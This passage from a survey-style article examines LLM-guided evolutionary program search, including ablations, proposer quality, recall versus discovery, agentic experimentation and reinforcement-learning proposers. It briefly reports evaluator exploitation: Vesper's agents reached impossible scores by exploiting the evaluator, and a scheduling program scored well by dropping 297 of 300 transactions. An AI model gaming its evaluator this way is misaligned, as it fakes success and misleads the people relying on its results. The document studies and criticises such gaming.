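Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that an edit raises the score when it has a given label with the odds when it doesn't. The ratio was 3.58 for outside libraries, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If 20 percent of edits without a given label raised the score, 28 percent of architectural changes and 47 percent of edits involving outside libraries would have done so.

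The result for libraries seems to support the view that the model brings human knowledge into the search. A library packages methods that experts have already worked out, and a random mutator could use one only if somebody had put it on the list of permitted edits. But the figure rests on just 104 edits, and the library label was the only one on which the model and a human checker agreed poorly. In the researchers' clearest example, the edit added two libraries for numerical optimisation and raised the score by 0.991, but the parent had placeholder text instead of a program, so almost any working program would have been an improvement.

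The odds ratios also don't show that tuning is wasted effort, since they measure how often an edit helps, not how much. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. Two thirds of all edits had more than one label, so a new algorithm often came with new constants. These figures are not enough to support Pelleriti and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gains come from a few rare types of edit.

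How much a model tunes numbers depends partly on whether the system asks for edits or full rewrites. On one contest problem, when a DeepSeek model edited passages of the program, 20 percent of the code lines it changed were earlier lines with different numbers. When it rewrote the whole program each time, the share fell to 2 percent. Heavy tuning in a run therefore doesn't show that the model was incapable of better changes.

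### Restoring deleted lines

In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines of code the model added were ones that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. One program used simulated annealing, a search that accepts fewer bad moves as it "cools". An edit changed its cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and a few iterations later another changed it back. Later edits deleted and restored the same line again.

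This supports one of the sceptics' claims, that the search doesn't reliably learn from its failures. The prompt shows the model a few programs but usually not what earlier edits removed. However, the repetition looks more like a narrow prior producing the same suggestions than like blind mutation, which would rarely reproduce a whole line exactly.

The 30 percent figure probably overstates the waste. Undoing a bad change can be sensible, and an appendix to the paper indicates that the figure also includes lines that differ only in numbers, comments or spacing.

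Keeping a record of what failed seems to help. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) had a model list the concepts in each program and compared the lists for high-scoring and low-scoring programs. Their system then favoured parents whose concepts were more typical of the high scorers. It improved faster than a system that chose parents by score alone, mostly because it learned which concepts to avoid.

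Few of the edits in a run contribute to its result. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, the best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. The other 90 or more proposals did not contribute directly. Still, a search that finds half a dozen useful changes, each building on the last, in only about 100 proposals is far from brute force.

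### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

To separate tuning from new structure, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as $p=s(\theta)$, where $s$ is the structure and $\theta$ is the list of adjustable numbers in it. They take a program with structure $s_0$ from the middle of a run, search for the best numbers, and calculate the tuning gap

$$\Delta(s_0)=f_{\text{evo}}-\max_{\theta} f\big(s_0(\theta)\big),$$

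where $f$ is the score and $f_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score of the whole run. A positive gap means that the run achieved something that tuning the earlier program did not.

A language model chose up to eight numbers in each program and a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses past results to decide which settings to try next, then tested 24 combinations. This improved 22 of 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best program from each one's own run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem finished at 0.521, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

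So a conventional optimiser could have replaced the later iterations in most of these runs. This is good evidence for the sceptical view of the late stages, and it fits the slow final stretch of FunSearch's best run on the large admissible set. It is weak evidence about the early stages, because the optimiser started with a structure that evolution had already found. Tuning the original seed programs in the same way would test how much that structure contributed. The optimiser also relied partly on a language model's knowledge, since a model had decided which numbers to vary and how far.

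### Lucky edits and lucky test cases

Pelleriti and colleagues took the prompts that had produced 36 breakthroughs and repeated each one ten times. If a breakthrough depends on a rare lucky sample, most repeats should fail. The new programs almost always ran, and the median one scored 76 percent as much as the original, though almost none was identical to it. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the exact program is not.

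The 76 percent is a share of the breakthrough's total score, not of its gain over the parent. If the parent scored 0.80 and the breakthrough 1.00, a replay that scored 0.76 would be worse than the parent. The cases also vary widely. Replays of one circle-packing breakthrough matched the original score almost exactly, but in another case half of the replays failed the evaluator. Measuring how much luck matters would require knowing how often a replay beats the parent.

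Some gains disappear on tests that the search didn't use. For the contest problems, public tests guided the search and private tests were held out. In 9 of 30 cases, the final program beat the seed on the public tests but did worse than the seed on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. Such losses can occur without a scorer exploit, because a program that does the intended task can still fit the public tests too closely.

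### Good proposers take small steps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that neither inventiveness nor capability was enough to make a model a good proposer. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, starting every model from the same solutions. In four of the tasks, the models evolved code, either to fit equations to data or to pack bins. In the other four, they evolved delivery-style routes between cities or prompts for another model.

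One-shot skill, which the researchers measured by the best of 12 direct attempts, explained only part of the difference between models. GPT-4o had the best one-shot average, 53 out of 100, and reached 77 after evolution. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a one-shot average of 43 but had the highest score after evolution, 82.

The refinement rate, which is the share of a model's valid proposals that score higher than the parents in the prompt, predicted final scores better than one-shot skill did. Once the researchers included it, one-shot skill no longer had a statistically significant effect, though all their measures together still explained only 37 percent of the variation in final scores. Part of the link between refinement rate and final scores is almost true by definition, since a search can only improve by producing better solutions.

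In a more informative experiment, the researchers replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a model that had similar one-shot skill but refined less well. Results on routes and bin packing got worse as the share of replacements grew, while the effect on prompts was weaker. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of refinement.

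Novelty, measured as the distance between a new solution and its nearest predecessor, did not predict final performance. It helped only when the search stayed concentrated around good solutions. This counts against the idea that the model mainly supplies variety from which selection picks the lucky finds. A successful model seems to make small changes that are more likely than most to help, which requires some knowledge of the code or the task, though not necessarily deep insight.

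Zhang and colleagues compared evolved functions by their outputs, whereas Pelleriti and colleagues classified changes to the code. This difference could explain why the finding appears to conflict with the high success rate of architectural changes. For example, replacing a slow algorithm with a fast one that gives nearly the same answers is a large change to the code but a small change in output.

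Most of the 15 models were old by the time the study appeared. They included GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and several versions of Llama 3, and the newest dated from 2025. A current model might solve some of these tasks so well in one attempt that refinement would matter less.

### Can a model say why an edit should help?

A model that understands its own proposals should be able to predict which will succeed. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested this in an evolutionary search that played Contexto, a game that ranks each guess by how similarly it is used to a hidden word, which has rank 1. Three models proposed words, estimated each one's chance of reaching the top 100, and gave a reason.

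| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | How often a success got higher confidence than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 71.7% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 62.5% |

The models' estimates of their chances were 4.8 to 9.3 times too high. The estimates still carried some information, since the values in the last column are above the 50 percent that random estimates would give. In Simonton's terms, the proposals were partly sighted. The model with the highest overconfidence ratio was also the worst at telling good proposals from bad ones, but Gemma, which was the best at this, was still badly overconfident.

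The reasons had no detectable effect on the rest of the search. The prompt for a variation on an earlier proposal normally included the reason for that proposal. The researchers replayed 754 of these prompts with the real reason, an unrelated one, meaningless filler, or no reason. The real reason did not lead to detectably better words, and any benefit was probably smaller than about 250 places in a ranking of tens of thousands of words. The reports also didn't become more accurate during the search, because selection depended only on the rank of the words.

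Pan and colleagues' results show that a plausible explanation next to an edit is not by itself evidence of insight, but they don't show that reasons are useless in program search. The models they tested wrote each reason after choosing their words, so it could not have influenced that choice, whereas AlphaEvolve's model can explain an idea before writing the edit. The models were also small, and guessing a word is very different from changing an algorithm. Pan and colleagues suggest doing the same kind of audit on program synthesis with graded tests.

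### Telling recall from discovery

A model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist when its training data ended. A result that beats every known record is therefore good evidence that the model didn't recall the answer, though it may still have recalled the method. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that automatically downloads the current records from Packomania, a public table of packings, and compares its own packings with them. A separate program checks the system's packings. The system broke ten of the records for $28.

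Most problems have no such table, so someone has to search for prior art, meaning earlier work that already contains the result. For matrix multiplication with 48 steps, whether the result was new depended heavily on what one counted as the same result. Proofs raise the same difficulty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study that used AI to screen 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. Experts judged that 13 had answers. Five of these seemed new, but the other eight were already in the literature.

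A failed search for prior art can't prove that none exists. After an AI system solved another Erdős problem, a forum participant with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) points out that one could still exist.

Another way to test for recall is to disguise a known problem. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) rewrites 100 physics equations as 111 less familiar problems by changing which quantity the model has to predict. The same change would turn the kinetic energy formula, $E=\tfrac12 mv^2$, into a problem about speed, with the answer $v=\sqrt{2E/m}$. The benchmark leaves out problems that a model can answer without looking at the data. The other part of the benchmark mixes known scientific terms with invented ones, according to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*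 (2026). A sharp drop in performance on disguised problems suggests recall, but success doesn't rule it out, because a model may recognise the original equation and rearrange it.

When a database of known answers exists, researchers can directly measure how much a search's output overlaps with it. In *LLEMA* (2025), a model asked to suggest materials for one electronics task named almost only compounds already in a standard database. Showing it earlier attempts reduced the overlap somewhat, and evolution with several islands reduced it further. So feedback can move a search away from memorized answers, although an unfamiliar material isn't necessarily a good one.

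The most direct test removes a model's knowledge of an algorithm and checks whether the model can find the algorithm again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 famous algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. To remove each algorithm, they trained a copy of the model by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the copy 128 attempts at a programming task whose time limit called for an efficient method. The copy could run code, and after each failure it received comments on what had gone wrong.

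Strassen's method, the one that AlphaEvolve improved on for 4×4 matrices, multiplies two 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. After the training, none of the three models rediscovered it. When given a step-by-step description in words, one model succeeded in 88 percent of its attempts and another in 25 percent, so these two could write the program once they had the idea.

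By contrast, the same two models recovered Dijkstra's shortest-route algorithm without hints in 88 and 56 percent of attempts. But they had not fully forgotten it. They still showed some knowledge of it in about a quarter of the test questions, so their success may be partly recall.

Of the 20 algorithms, 9 were not recovered by any model without hints. The ones the models recovered tended to be simpler. Even without retraining, preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points on average, which suggests that the name helps the model retrieve the method.

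The training can also damage other abilities, which would make a model look less inventive than it is. After one model forgot how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in data compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 46 percent. Another model failed to reinvent the same algorithm even though its score had hardly changed, so this damage doesn't explain every failure.

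Feedback made one model succeed more often on algorithms it could already recover, but did not help it recover new ones. Comments on failed attempts raised its average success rate from 20.5 to 30.1 percent, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6 percent, but the model recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. Their set-up also had no archive of programs to build on.

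## Proposers that run experiments and learn

A random mutator gathers no information about a program before changing it, and it doesn't improve with practice. The models in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve partly share these limits. They receive earlier programs and scores, but they can't run code before proposing a program, and their weights stay fixed throughout a run. Some newer systems let the model run experiments before it submits a program, and others train the model on the search's results.

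### Experiments between submissions

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether experiments help. The system has an archive and three islands. On each island, an agent (a language model that can use tools) works through one long conversation. The agent edits a program, writes scripts to investigate it and reads their output. It can run up to ten scripts before each submission for official scoring. In the control version, the agent can't run scripts, but everything else is the same, including the number of submissions.

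One task was the version of online bin packing used in FunSearch, with bins of 150 units and items of 20 to 100. The agents knew how the items were generated but couldn't see the test sequences. The table shows how many more bins the final programs used than a theoretical minimum, on a public set of sequences not used in the search. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
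|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.92% | 5.12% | 5.12% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.14% | 5.61% | 4.95% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.10% | 5.32% | 5.50% |

FunSearch's own program had an excess of 5.3 percent, and the best-fit heuristic had 5.8 percent. Experiments also helped with every model on a second task, writing rules for scheduling jobs in a factory. Without experiments, the agents did no better than OpenEvolve, so the long conversation alone was not enough.

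One agent's first submission shows what the experiments contributed. The agent simulated 400 sequences and found that 58 percent of the space wasted by best fit was in gaps of less than 20 units, which no item can fill. It then estimated $U(L)$, the space that a bin with $L$ units left would eventually waste. For gaps below 20, $U(L)$ is simply $L$. For larger ones it was about 7 to 11, because later items usually fill most of the space. The new rule gives each possible placement of an item of size $s$ the score

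$$U(L)-U(L-s),$$

which is the expected reduction in waste.

Suppose $U$ is 9 for every gap above 20. Putting an item of size 55 in a bin with 70 units left scores $9-15=-6$, while putting an item of size 68 there scores $9-2=7$. Opening a new bin for the item of size 55 scores 0, so the rule does that and leaves the old bin for an item that fits better. Herrmann and Pallez had found the same idea by analyzing FunSearch's program. The idea may have come from the agent's training data, but the agents that ran no experiments used the same models and did much worse.

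Experiments don't eliminate trial and error. The agent tuned its rule by adjusting 13 numbers and testing the changes on its simulated sequences, and none of these tests counted as submissions. In five of six comparisons, AgenticEvolve matched OpenEvolve's final result within 20 submissions, although OpenEvolve had up to 180. Needing fewer submissions saves a lot of time if official tests are slow, but the system may not have tried fewer things overall.

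For the same money, AgenticEvolve did better than OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen, and about as well with GLM. Experiments made each run several times as expensive as a run of the control version, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the control would catch up on an equal budget.

Several systems also tried to recover 12 equations from data. AgenticEvolve found the right form for 11, compared with 6 without experiments and 1 for PySR, a genetic programming system that uses no language model. There was only one run per problem, but one case shows why experiments helped. A formula for population growth contained a wave of unknown frequency, and the standard fitting routine kept settling on the wrong frequency. Agents that could run scripts tried many frequencies on the data, and two of the three had the exact form in their first submission. An agent without scripts tried frequencies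 through the official evaluator and reached the right one on its 107th submission.

### Hypotheses without new measurements

In *The Little Scientist*, Travis Smith (2026), an independent researcher, built an agent that had to follow the scientific method. Before each change to a program, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and predicted the score. Afterwards it compared the prediction with the result and updated its notes. Smith used the agent to develop a program that finds patterns in DNA where particular proteins bind. The program scored 0.842 on a measure of how well the patterns distinguish real binding sites from shuffled DNA, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

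Smith then tested whether the results were due to the method, fixing the main comparisons in advance. Smith ran ten versions of the agent ten times each, with 15 scored attempts per run. One version followed the full method, four each left out one part of it, and one received only a minimal prompt with the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and its last attempt. The other four included an agent with no prescribed method. For comparison, Smith collected 202 independent attempts made without access to earlier results.

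| Method | Average best score after 15 attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | 6.9 million |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 0.854 | 49.8 million |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 111 million |

The full method did worse than independent sampling and used more than seven times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat one of the two sets of independent attempts, and only the minimal prompt clearly beat both. The agents also predicted scores poorly. Depending on the version, the actual score fell inside the predicted range 32 to 61 percent of the time, and most wrong predictions were too optimistic.

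These results can be reconciled with *AgenticEvolve* because the two experiments removed different things. Smith's versions differed in their prompts and feedback, but all of them could write and test code. Peng and colleagues took away the ability to run experiments. A model can therefore benefit from a new measurement without benefiting from an instruction to write down a hypothesis about it. Another of Smith's comparisons fits this explanation. Among agents without the scientific method, those that saw detailed results for each dataset reached an average best score of 0.861, compared with 0.823 for those that saw only a summary score.

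Smith draws a stronger conclusion, that such agents can't reason beyond what they learned in training. The main evidence is a separate test on real genomic data, where the best program from any of the ten versions scored 0.8774 and the best independent attempt scored 0.8757. But Smith picked both programs by their scores on this test, which would not be available during a search. The best independent attempt had scored only 0.802 during the search, so anyone choosing by that score would probably have passed it over. The model could evidently write a program that good in one attempt, but sampling would not reliably have found it.

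The minimal prompt's advantage also disappeared on the genomic data, where its best program scored 0.8740. In one run of another version, the score used in the search rose to 1.02 while the genomic score fell from 0.844 to 0.699, so some of the apparent progress was overfitting. The experiment used one model, GLM-4.7, on a problem that biologists have worked on for three decades, so the model's prior was probably unusually useful.

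### Fewer programs, more work on each

If experiments make each proposal better, a fixed budget may produce better results when used for a few well-tested programs than for many quick ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared the two approaches on packing 26 circles. Its system, Vesper, uses agents that can read files, run code and correct mistakes before submitting a program. With 40 million tokens, Vesper produced 452 programs and reached a total radius of 2.63599. OpenEvolve, using the same model and number of tokens, produced 1,510 programs and reached 2.541. Vesper also did better with a cheaper model, producing 110 programs to OpenEvolve's 1,487.

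Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that thinking longer about each program is more efficient than producing more programs. But Vesper's agents also ran their code, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of thinking from that of testing. In *AgenticEvolve*, the DeepSeek model wrote 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, mostly reasoning, when OpenEvolve used it, and about 1,000 when it could run experiments. The shorter responses led to better programs. Weindel and Heckel had also found that longer reasoning without tools wasn't worthwhile, so testing is the more likely explanation for Vesper's lead.

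OpenEvolve was also a weak baseline here. Gideoni and colleagues had reached 2.632 on the same problem for $20, using independent sampling and different models, while a larger OpenEvolve run in the Vesper study reached only 2.502 for $392. The study covers one task with only two runs per version, so its results are suggestive at best.

Agents that can inspect the evaluator can also exploit it. Without a check on the winning programs, Vesper recorded scores above 10 billion, although the radii in the best known packing add up to only about 2.636. When a second agent reviewed the programs, it rejected 8 to 17 percent of the stronger model's programs for exploiting the evaluator, and none of the cheaper model's.

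### Training the proposer on its own programs

Another option is to change the model itself during the search, through reinforcement learning. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, added this to a system like FunSearch and called the result EvoTune. It repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** The system puts two programs from the archive and their scores into a prompt, and the model writes several new ones.
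2. **Collect.** The evaluator scores the new programs, and the working ones enter the archive.
3. **Train.** After a set number of rounds, the system pairs better and worse responses to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the better ones.
4. **Search again.** The updated model replaces the old one.

For a prompt $x$ with a better response $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$, the training minimises

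$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives a response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability after training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Before training, both fractions are 1 and the bracket is 0. If training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes $2-0.5=1.5$ and the loss falls.

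Training can make a model repeat a few successful programs, which would harm the search. Surina and colleagues therefore chose a formula that preserves more variety than the usual one. Each update also restarts from the original model and uses good programs from the whole search, not just recent ones.

The experiments tested three small models on bin packing, finding short routes between cities, and fitting blocks into a grid. Each version had ten runs, with 22,400 programs per run. For every model and task, EvoTune did better than the same system without training. The table shows the average gap from the optimum for the 50 best bin-packing programs on new test cases, so lower is better.

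| Model | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.19 | 2.80 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 2.97 | 2.82 |

Training helped, but untrained Granite still beat trained Llama, so in this case what a model had learned before the search could matter more than what it learned during it. The comparison gives the trained and untrained versions the same number of programs but doesn't count the compute used for training.

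### Does the trained model get better at other problems?

EvoTune's programs worked on new test cases, which shows that the programs generalise but not that the model has become better at discovery in general. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the model itself. At each step, the system takes 32 programs from a large archive and the model writes 16 new versions of each. Training makes a new version more likely if it scores above the average of its group of 16 and less likely if it scores below.

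On circle packing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average best total of 2.35 with training, but only 2.10 without it, even with three times as many steps. A model with 8 billion parameters did so well without training that training changed only the fifth decimal place of its total.

The researchers then applied the small model, after 150 steps of training on circle packing, to two other mathematical problems without further training. On average it did considerably better than the original model, though its best results were only slightly better. It often matched models trained on those problems. This experiment is close to the transfer test proposed earlier.

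A small model could improve just by learning to format its edits correctly. To check this, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for valid edits regardless of their score. On an autocorrelation problem where lower is better, the model trained this way averaged 1.678, about the same as the untrained model's 1.677, while the model trained on the real score averaged 1.641. Training on the real score had taught the model more than the format. It may have learned a general habit, such as making bolder changes or using a proper optimiser, which would help on many problems without being new mathematics.

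Training also needed the archive. When every attempt started from the original program, the trained model did worse than an untrained model that could build on earlier programs. Without the archive's partial progress to build on, a model has very few successes to learn from.

### Rewarding the best result

Training that raises a model's average score need not improve its best program, as the Hill Sampling experiments showed. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective to favour the best result. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximises

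$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\,e^{\beta R(s,a)}\right],$$

where $s$ is a program from the archive, $a$ is the model's response to it, $R$ is the resulting score and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The exponential gives high scores much more weight, and a larger $\beta$ increases this effect.

Suppose one model always scores 1, while another scores 5 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.5. With $\beta=2$, however, the formula gives the first model 2 and the second $\log(0.9+0.1e^{10})\approx 7.7$, so training favours the model that occasionally does very well. The system applies the same idea to its archive, where it rates each program by its best offspring rather than its average offspring and adds a bonus for programs it has rarely tried.

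Each TTT-Discover run trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on a single problem for 50 steps of 512 attempts and cost about $500. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also set a record for the first autocorrelation inequality but not the second. Its programs would have won two past programming contests. On the Erdős problem, 25,600 independent samples from the model before this training also beat AlphaEvolve, with 0.380906, so the training was not necessary for a record there.

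Training made a much bigger difference in a competition to write fast code for graphics processors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the training in one test and the archive in another, keeping the number of attempts the same.

| Training | Archive | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the best score | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
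| For the best score | Yes | 1,203 |

Only the combination in the last row beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. The archive alone cut the time by 61 percent, and training for the best score cut it by a further 42 percent. Training for the average hardly helped, which may be why Hill Sampling did well without training its model's weights. These figures appear to come from one run per version, so the smaller differences could be luck.

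### New knowledge or a narrower focus?

TTT-Discover aims only to solve one problem, and its researchers did not test whether the trained model is better at others. The search measured speed on only one type of Nvidia processor, but its fastest program also beat the best human entries on three other types of processor. The competition's organisers wrote that the program's strategy resembled that of the best human solutions but was better executed, mainly because it combined more operations into single steps to reduce memory traffic.

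This looks more like a narrower focus than a new idea. The model already knew the techniques, and training made it more likely to use the right combination. But the information about which combination was fastest came from running programs rather than from human-written text, so it was new knowledge, even if it was useful mainly for one task.

One could separate the two explanations by giving the original and trained models the same starting program and sampling many edits from each. If the original model sometimes makes the winning edit, training has mainly made that edit more likely. If the original model never makes it in a very large sample, training has probably added an ability that was absent or negligible before. Repeating the comparison on a related problem would measure transfer. Both tests are practical because the model's weights are open.

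Training on many problems might also produce more general skills than training on one. *HarnessTTT* (2026) contrasts TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with the Finch models, which learn from records of searches on many tasks.

### What these systems mean for the three views

The sceptical view is hardest to maintain for *AgenticEvolve*. An agent that measures where a program wastes space and designs a rule to reduce that waste uses information about what its edit is for, which a mutator doesn't. The sceptics still have a good case against treating scientific language as evidence of scientific reasoning, since Smith's agents did better without most of it. They can also say that much of an agent's experimenting is still trial and error, done inside the agent instead of in the evolutionary search.

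The view that the model mainly contributes human knowledge explains why EvoTune's results depended so much on the original model, and why the winning graphics program used familiar techniques. But it can't fully explain why the same model improves after training on scores. Such a system starts from human knowledge, and the evaluator then adds information that may never have appeared in the training data.

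These results fit best with the view that search and insight differ in degree. After training, a model can make in one attempt an edit that it previously made only rarely, so earlier trials have become part of its prior. Campbell described blind variation producing shortcuts in this way, and here researchers can compare the model before and after training. The evidence for transfer is still narrow, because *ThetaEvolve* tested transfer only on other optimisation problems for which people had already chosen the score and written a starting program.

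## What the results imply for fully automated researchers

Evolutionary program search automates one part of research, which is improving a solution that a computer can score. A fully automated researcher would also have to choose the problem, decide how to measure success and judge what the results mean. People draw different conclusions from program search about how far AI is from doing all this, depending on where they think the insight in the solutions comes from.

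### Three predictions and what they assume

If a good prior and enough trials are sufficient, AI can take over research wherever there is a sound evaluator that takes little compute to run, and more computing power will produce more discoveries. Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this position when they announced AlphaEvolve. They wrote that it could work on any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can check, and that it might transform fields such as materials science and drug discovery.

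This assumes that the score measures what researchers want, even when a search optimizes heavily for that score. A computer can quickly estimate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, for example, but finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years.

The claim about computing power also depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Suppose there are 100 open problems, and the chances that a single proposal solves them are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from near certainty to 1 in 10 billion. A search with $N$ proposals per problem solves most of the problems with a chance above $1/N$, so a thousand proposals per problem solve about 30 problems and a million solve about 60. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds only about ten more, and so does using a model that is ten times as likely to solve each of the hard problems.

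If the model's insight comes from people, progress may instead slow as the search uses up known ideas. Lenat and Brown's explanation of why AM stalled is an early version of this argument. The argument assumes that few valuable combinations of existing ideas remain, and that new discoveries don't become material for later ones. Ways around the limit include training a model on its own successful programs and putting a discovery into the next prompt.

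The remaining possibility is that people supply the decisive formulation, which would make choosing and posing problems the bottleneck. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) predict this for computer systems research in *Barbarians at the Gate*, where they expect researchers to act more like academic advisers who define problems and guide AI assistants towards solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that many details of an experiment became clear to AlphaEvolve's users only when the first results arrived, which suggests that people continue defining the problem after a search starts.

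But formulation will remain a bottleneck only if models can't learn to do it. The experiments on formulations don't show that they can't, because they mostly compared good formulations with poor ones rather than people's formulations with models'.

### AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google

Google's own computing problems suit AlphaEvolve well. One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This program produced the 0.7 percent gain in data-centre resources, and by May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. Engineers can read and debug it, which makes it easier to deploy.

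AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies large matrices, by 23 percent. This produced the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19 percent less time, so it must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, the system has contributed slightly to its own development. But the effect on training time is too small to produce rapid self-improvement. Ten successive cuts of 1 percent would reduce training time by less than 10 percent. Saving expert time may speed up research more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

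More recent gains follow the same pattern. In its summary of a later Google DeepMind update, daily.dev reports that AlphaEvolve cut write amplification, the extra data a database writes to storage for each change, by 20 percent in Google's Spanner database. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models, and the software company Schrödinger trained models of the forces between atoms four times as fast.

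These results support the prediction that search can automate work that has a good evaluator, at least for making computers faster. But they are successes selected by a company, so they don't show how often the method fails.

### Which systems problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues argue that much of computer systems research has the evaluators this approach needs. In a brief survey of leading conferences, they found that the main contribution of over a third of papers was an algorithm for improving performance. Researchers can test such an algorithm by running it on typical workloads, often in a simulator.

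The method works best when the change affects only a small part of a system, such as a scheduler. It suits consensus protocols less well, because these coordinate many machines and their parts interact in complicated ways. The method also needs an easy way to tell which of two solutions is better and whether both do the same job. No general procedure can check whether a database query still does the same job after an arbitrary change.

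Tests must also be quick and cheap, since a search may need hundreds or thousands of them. If each takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, a search could last for years. Cheng and colleagues also expect less benefit where people can give a problem directly to a conventional solver, which fits the solvers' strong results on hexagon packing.

The team applied the method to 11 tasks, mostly with OpenEvolve. Each search cost at most $20 and took at most 12 hours, but people spent a few hours to a few days preparing each one.

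One of the best results came from balancing the load in a mixture-of-experts model, a language model divided into specialised parts called experts. The experts run on different graphics processors, and busy experts need extra copies. An open-source algorithm took about 540 milliseconds to rearrange the experts. An unpublished algorithm from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds, and OpenEvolve's took 3.7 and balanced the load equally well. OpenEvolve's algorithm was therefore about five times as fast as the company's, although a summary table in the paper lists the improvement as twofold.

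OpenEvolve's program assigns experts to processors in a zigzag, reversing direction on each pass. The company's algorithm uses the same idea, but it was never public, so the model is unlikely to have seen it in training. However, a similar idea is well known from the "snake draft", in which sports teams reverse the order of picking after each round, so the model may have applied an existing principle to a new problem.

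The zigzag brought no gain when it first appeared and sometimes made the balance worse. The large improvement came when later programs used it at several stages. A search that kept only ideas that immediately raised the score could have missed this improvement.

In transaction scheduling, which Oved and colleagues also used as a test, OpenEvolve found a new algorithm only after people changed the problem. Under the original constraints, it only rediscovered the best published algorithm, probably because that algorithm was in the model's training data. The researchers then posed an easier version, which let the algorithm take longer and rearrange the whole batch. For this version, OpenEvolve found an algorithm whose schedule took 34 percent less time than the published algorithm's.

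Human advice could also do harm. A hint about grouping transactions steered the search towards worse designs, and without it the search found a rule that was 30 percent faster. In a task about renting cheap cloud computers that the provider can reclaim at any time, the search did better when it started from a simple program than when it started from the best published one.

Cheng and colleagues are perhaps too confident that solutions are easy to check. As they point out, one can easily verify whether a load balancer has scheduled every task, but somebody has to include that check. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, a transaction-scheduling program got its high score by leaving out 297 of 300 transactions. An evaluator can therefore be unsound even on a problem that suits the method.

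If people keep doing the rest of the work, automating the search can speed up research only so much. Suppose AI reduces the time for a share $a$ of a project to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

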